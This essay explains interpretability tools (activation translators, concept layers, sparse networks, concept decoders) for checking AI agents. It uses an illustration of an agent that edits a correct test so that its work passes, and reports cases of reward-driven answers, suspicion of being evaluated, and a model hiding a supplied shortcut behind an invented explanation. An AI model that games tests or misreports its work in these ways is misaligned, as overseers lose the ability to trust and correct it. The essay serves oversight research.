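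The inspector could first check whether the translator makes the same claim at neighboring tokens, since repeated claims are more reliable. A better check uses the state saved just before the change. Suppose she restarts the system from that state 100 times, and it changes the test in 60 runs. She then adds a note from the shop confirming that December 29 is correct and repeats the 100 runs. If the system now changes the test in only 3, its belief about the date mattered, and the written reason was largely right. If it still changes the test in 55, the written reason explains very little. The translator's account would then be more plausible but not proven, because the model might change tests out of habit, whether or not it expects anyone to look.

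She could test the translator's claim more directly by editing it, as Fraser-Taliente's team did in a toy case. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it answered 42. The reward appeared in the translator's descriptions but not in the model's answer. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, reconstructed the activations and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur on Anthropic's public service.

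*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar disagreement. It describes a tool that reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts and answers questions using only that list. When Llama 3.1 8B refused to help with 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. The researchers asked the tool whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the time the tool mentioned legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts and responsibility.

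Huang and colleagues count this as support for the tool's answer, because a separate procedure produced the labels. But the requests were for help with crimes such as building a bomb, so a legal concept could have been active just because the requests were about crime. Nobody suppressed the concept to see whether the model would still refuse. An inspector could conclude that the model represented something about the law, but not that this was why it refused.

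Their evidence is better for the explanation of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and times and dates appeared in about 30% of the tool's answers about such comparisons. Date concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error, so an intervention also supports the explanation.

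In Anthropic's blackmail test, the translator detected suspicion of a test less often than Opus 4.6 expressed it in writing. The researchers translated only 50 random tokens from answers that ran to thousands. If a suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token answer, 50 random positions have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. So if the translator's descriptions never mention cheating during the repair, the inspector has learned very little.

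### The parts compared

| Part | What it reveals | Largest system so far | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Intermediate steps and stated reasons | Leading commercial models, such as GPT-6 Astra | Longer outputs, and developers can't correct the text directly | Leaves out whatever the model doesn't need to write |
| Concept layer | Concepts that contributed to each token | Steerling-8B, with 8 billion weights | About 4% of the weights; effect on performance at this size unknown | Doesn't show how earlier layers arrived at the concepts |
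| Activation translator | Themes that the model's text may omit | Claude Mythos Preview | About 500 tokens for each position it describes | Invents details and misses things |
| Memory and tool records | Exactly what the system read, ran and changed | Commercial agents, though few keep detailed logs | Storage and engineering work | Don't explain why |
| Sparse network | How a simple decision follows from its input | Models with tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing of an equally capable dense model | Covers only the decisions that reach it |

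The translator also has to be trained for the model it reads. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took Fraser-Taliente's team a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

Developers have used reasoning text, translators and records with very capable models, but not concept layers or sparse networks. Steerling-8B's main training run included little code, so it probably couldn't do the repair. Anyone building the combined system today would have to leave out the concept layer or accept a much weaker model.

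### Joining a sparse network to a dense one

In the illustration, the sparse network receives text. This is the easiest connection to build, and an inspector can read everything sent over it. But the network can't take into account what the main model knows or intends. It also has to receive the actual lines, not the model's summary of them. If it received the summary "corrects an outdated date" instead, its steps could all be readable and its decision would still depend on a false description.

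The alternative is to connect the two networks internally with bridges, which convert the activations of one into those of the other. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's own channels. A bridge could therefore have an SAE's weaknesses. If the conversion lost the distinction between an outdated test and an inconvenient one, the sparse network's reasoning would be clear but based on bad input. Gao's team has tried bridges only between four-layer models.

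A model by Drori, one of those that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, combines the two kinds of network differently. It has a sparse core, where the reasoning is meant to happen, and a dense final step that turns the result into token scores. This keeps more of the model's capability than making everything sparse. A smaller share of its weights had a reliable explanation than in the sparse model trained on code. The dense step may not be the reason, because the two models were trained on different text, but people can't trace that step the way they can trace the sparse core.

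### Whether labels and translations mean the same thing

Suppose the concept layer outputs "testing" and the translator's description also contains that word. The match isn't enough to show that the two agree. The concept's label comes from passages about tests, while the translator's word could refer to a software test the model is working on or to the model's suspicion that somebody is testing it. Fraser-Taliente's team ran into a similar problem when they built an automatic grader to find suspicions of being tested. The grader had to separate descriptions that referred to an evaluation from those that only described an exam question or a coding task. It agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 examples, so a careful reader can usually tell which meaning is intended.

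The two tools also read different states. The concept layer sits after the last transformer layer, while the translator reads a layer around halfway or two-thirds of the way through the model. A concept could be active in only one of these places without either tool being wrong.

Training does little to align the meanings of SAE features and the autoencoder's descriptions. As Šekrst and Geld explain, SAE features get their labels later, when someone inspects them, while an autoencoder's descriptions use ordinary English from the start. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) adds that training compares each description with a single target activation, not with a set of alternatives, so it doesn't push the description to rule out other accounts. For example, "Works on a failing test" would fit both an honest repair and a dishonest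 one.

Researchers have some ways to compare the two vocabularies. Fraser-Taliente's team found that SAE features generally supported their translator's claims, although the claims were often more specific than the features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a model that receives the direction of a single SAE feature and writes an explanation of the feature. Developers could give such a model each direction in a concept layer and check whether its explanation matches the label. The method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* starts with a phrase and scores how well the activations support it against competing phrases, so an inspector could compare the support for "outdated test" and "inconvenient test". Nobody has used these methods to match a concept layer with a translator.

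### Keeping the parts matched as the model changes

Developers train a translator on one version of a model, but they update their models often. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that translators still work on lightly fine-tuned versions, explaining nearly as much of the variance as before. But that figure is an average, so it could stay high even if the translator missed the one thing that had changed.

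*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more demanding test, using 12 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The translators were trained on the original versions of these models, and their descriptions of the fine-tuned versions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They couldn't have copied the word from the models' output, because it never appears there. This partly answers the common objection that translators only rewrite the nearby text, though they might still have guessed the word from the hints. An agent trained for months on coding tasks would also differ from its original far more than these models did.

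Developers may also want to use what they find to correct the model, but training it against the translator's descriptions could make the translator useless. Goodfire wants to guide training with interpretability and says it can do so deliberately. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a LessWrong post, reports that the company splits each training update into components with recognizable meanings and chooses which ones to apply. After the failed repair, for example, developers might keep a component for handling dates and discard one for pleasing the reviewer. This differs from penalizing a readout, but the post leaves open whether the difference is enough. The method would also work only if the components match their labels.

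### Training the interpreter end to end

In the illustration, a person has to reconcile five separate sources of evidence. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 post that accompanied the paper on Predictive Concept Decoders, proposes training one AI assistant to do the interpreting. Developers would train it on a very large amount of data to do a task, such as predicting what an intervention will do, that it could do well only by learning something about a model's internals. They would then make what it had learned readable, for example by forcing the information through a short list of concepts.

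Predictive Concept Decoders follow this recipe:

1. Llama reads 32 tokens of web text.
2. An encoder takes Llama's activations at each of the last 16 tokens and keeps the 16 most active concepts out of 32,768.
3. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trained addition, receives only these concepts and predicts the next 16 tokens of the text. Training adjusts the encoder and the addition together.
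4. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama believes about a user.

The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its concepts to a particular answer. The decoder receives only the concepts, so an inspector can trace any answer to a limited list. Labels and translations come from one system, which partly solves the problem of matching them. However, the concepts don't control Llama, whereas the main model's output in the illustration passes through the concept layer.

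The tool found things that Llama didn't report. In one test, the researchers asked Llama for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, Llama tended to invent a clever trick and leave out the hint, but the decoder often revealed it. The concept list makes the decoder's answers traceable, but it made them less accurate in these cases. The decoder was best at revealing the shortcut when the researchers removed the list and let it read the activations directly. Removing the list also more than tripled its success at recognizing one kind of jailbreak.

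The labels can also be a poor guide to what the decoder infers from a concept. In one example, the question was whether Llama assumed a user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could use these concepts as evidence of a man, but a person reading the labels would have to guess why they mattered.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests replacing the list with something more structured, such as logical statements. This would help with the repair, because "the system changed the date in the test, and the test was right" is only one of several stories that fit the list "test, date, change". The post also suggests rewarding the assistant for how well people do when they use its answers. Fraser-Taliente's team have a related plan to train translators on many tasks at once, including predicting the results of experiments on a model's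 activations.

Unlike the illustration, these proposals let developers grade an assistant against what the model actually does and improve it with more data and computing. The post's author expects that, with enough of both, the assistant would understand the model completely. The evidence so far is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that their concepts stopped getting much easier to interpret after about 100 million tokens of training, a small amount by current standards, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them.

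An assistant can also predict behavior without using information about the mechanism. If systems that fail three times usually change the test, it could predict the change from the three failures alone. The post's suggestion of having the assistant predict the effects of interventions is better, because it would need information about what happens when, say, the shop confirms the date. For the delivery program, the assistant would also have to process thousands of tokens of reasoning and several rounds of edits, while the encoder in Huang's experiments learned from 16 tokens at a time.
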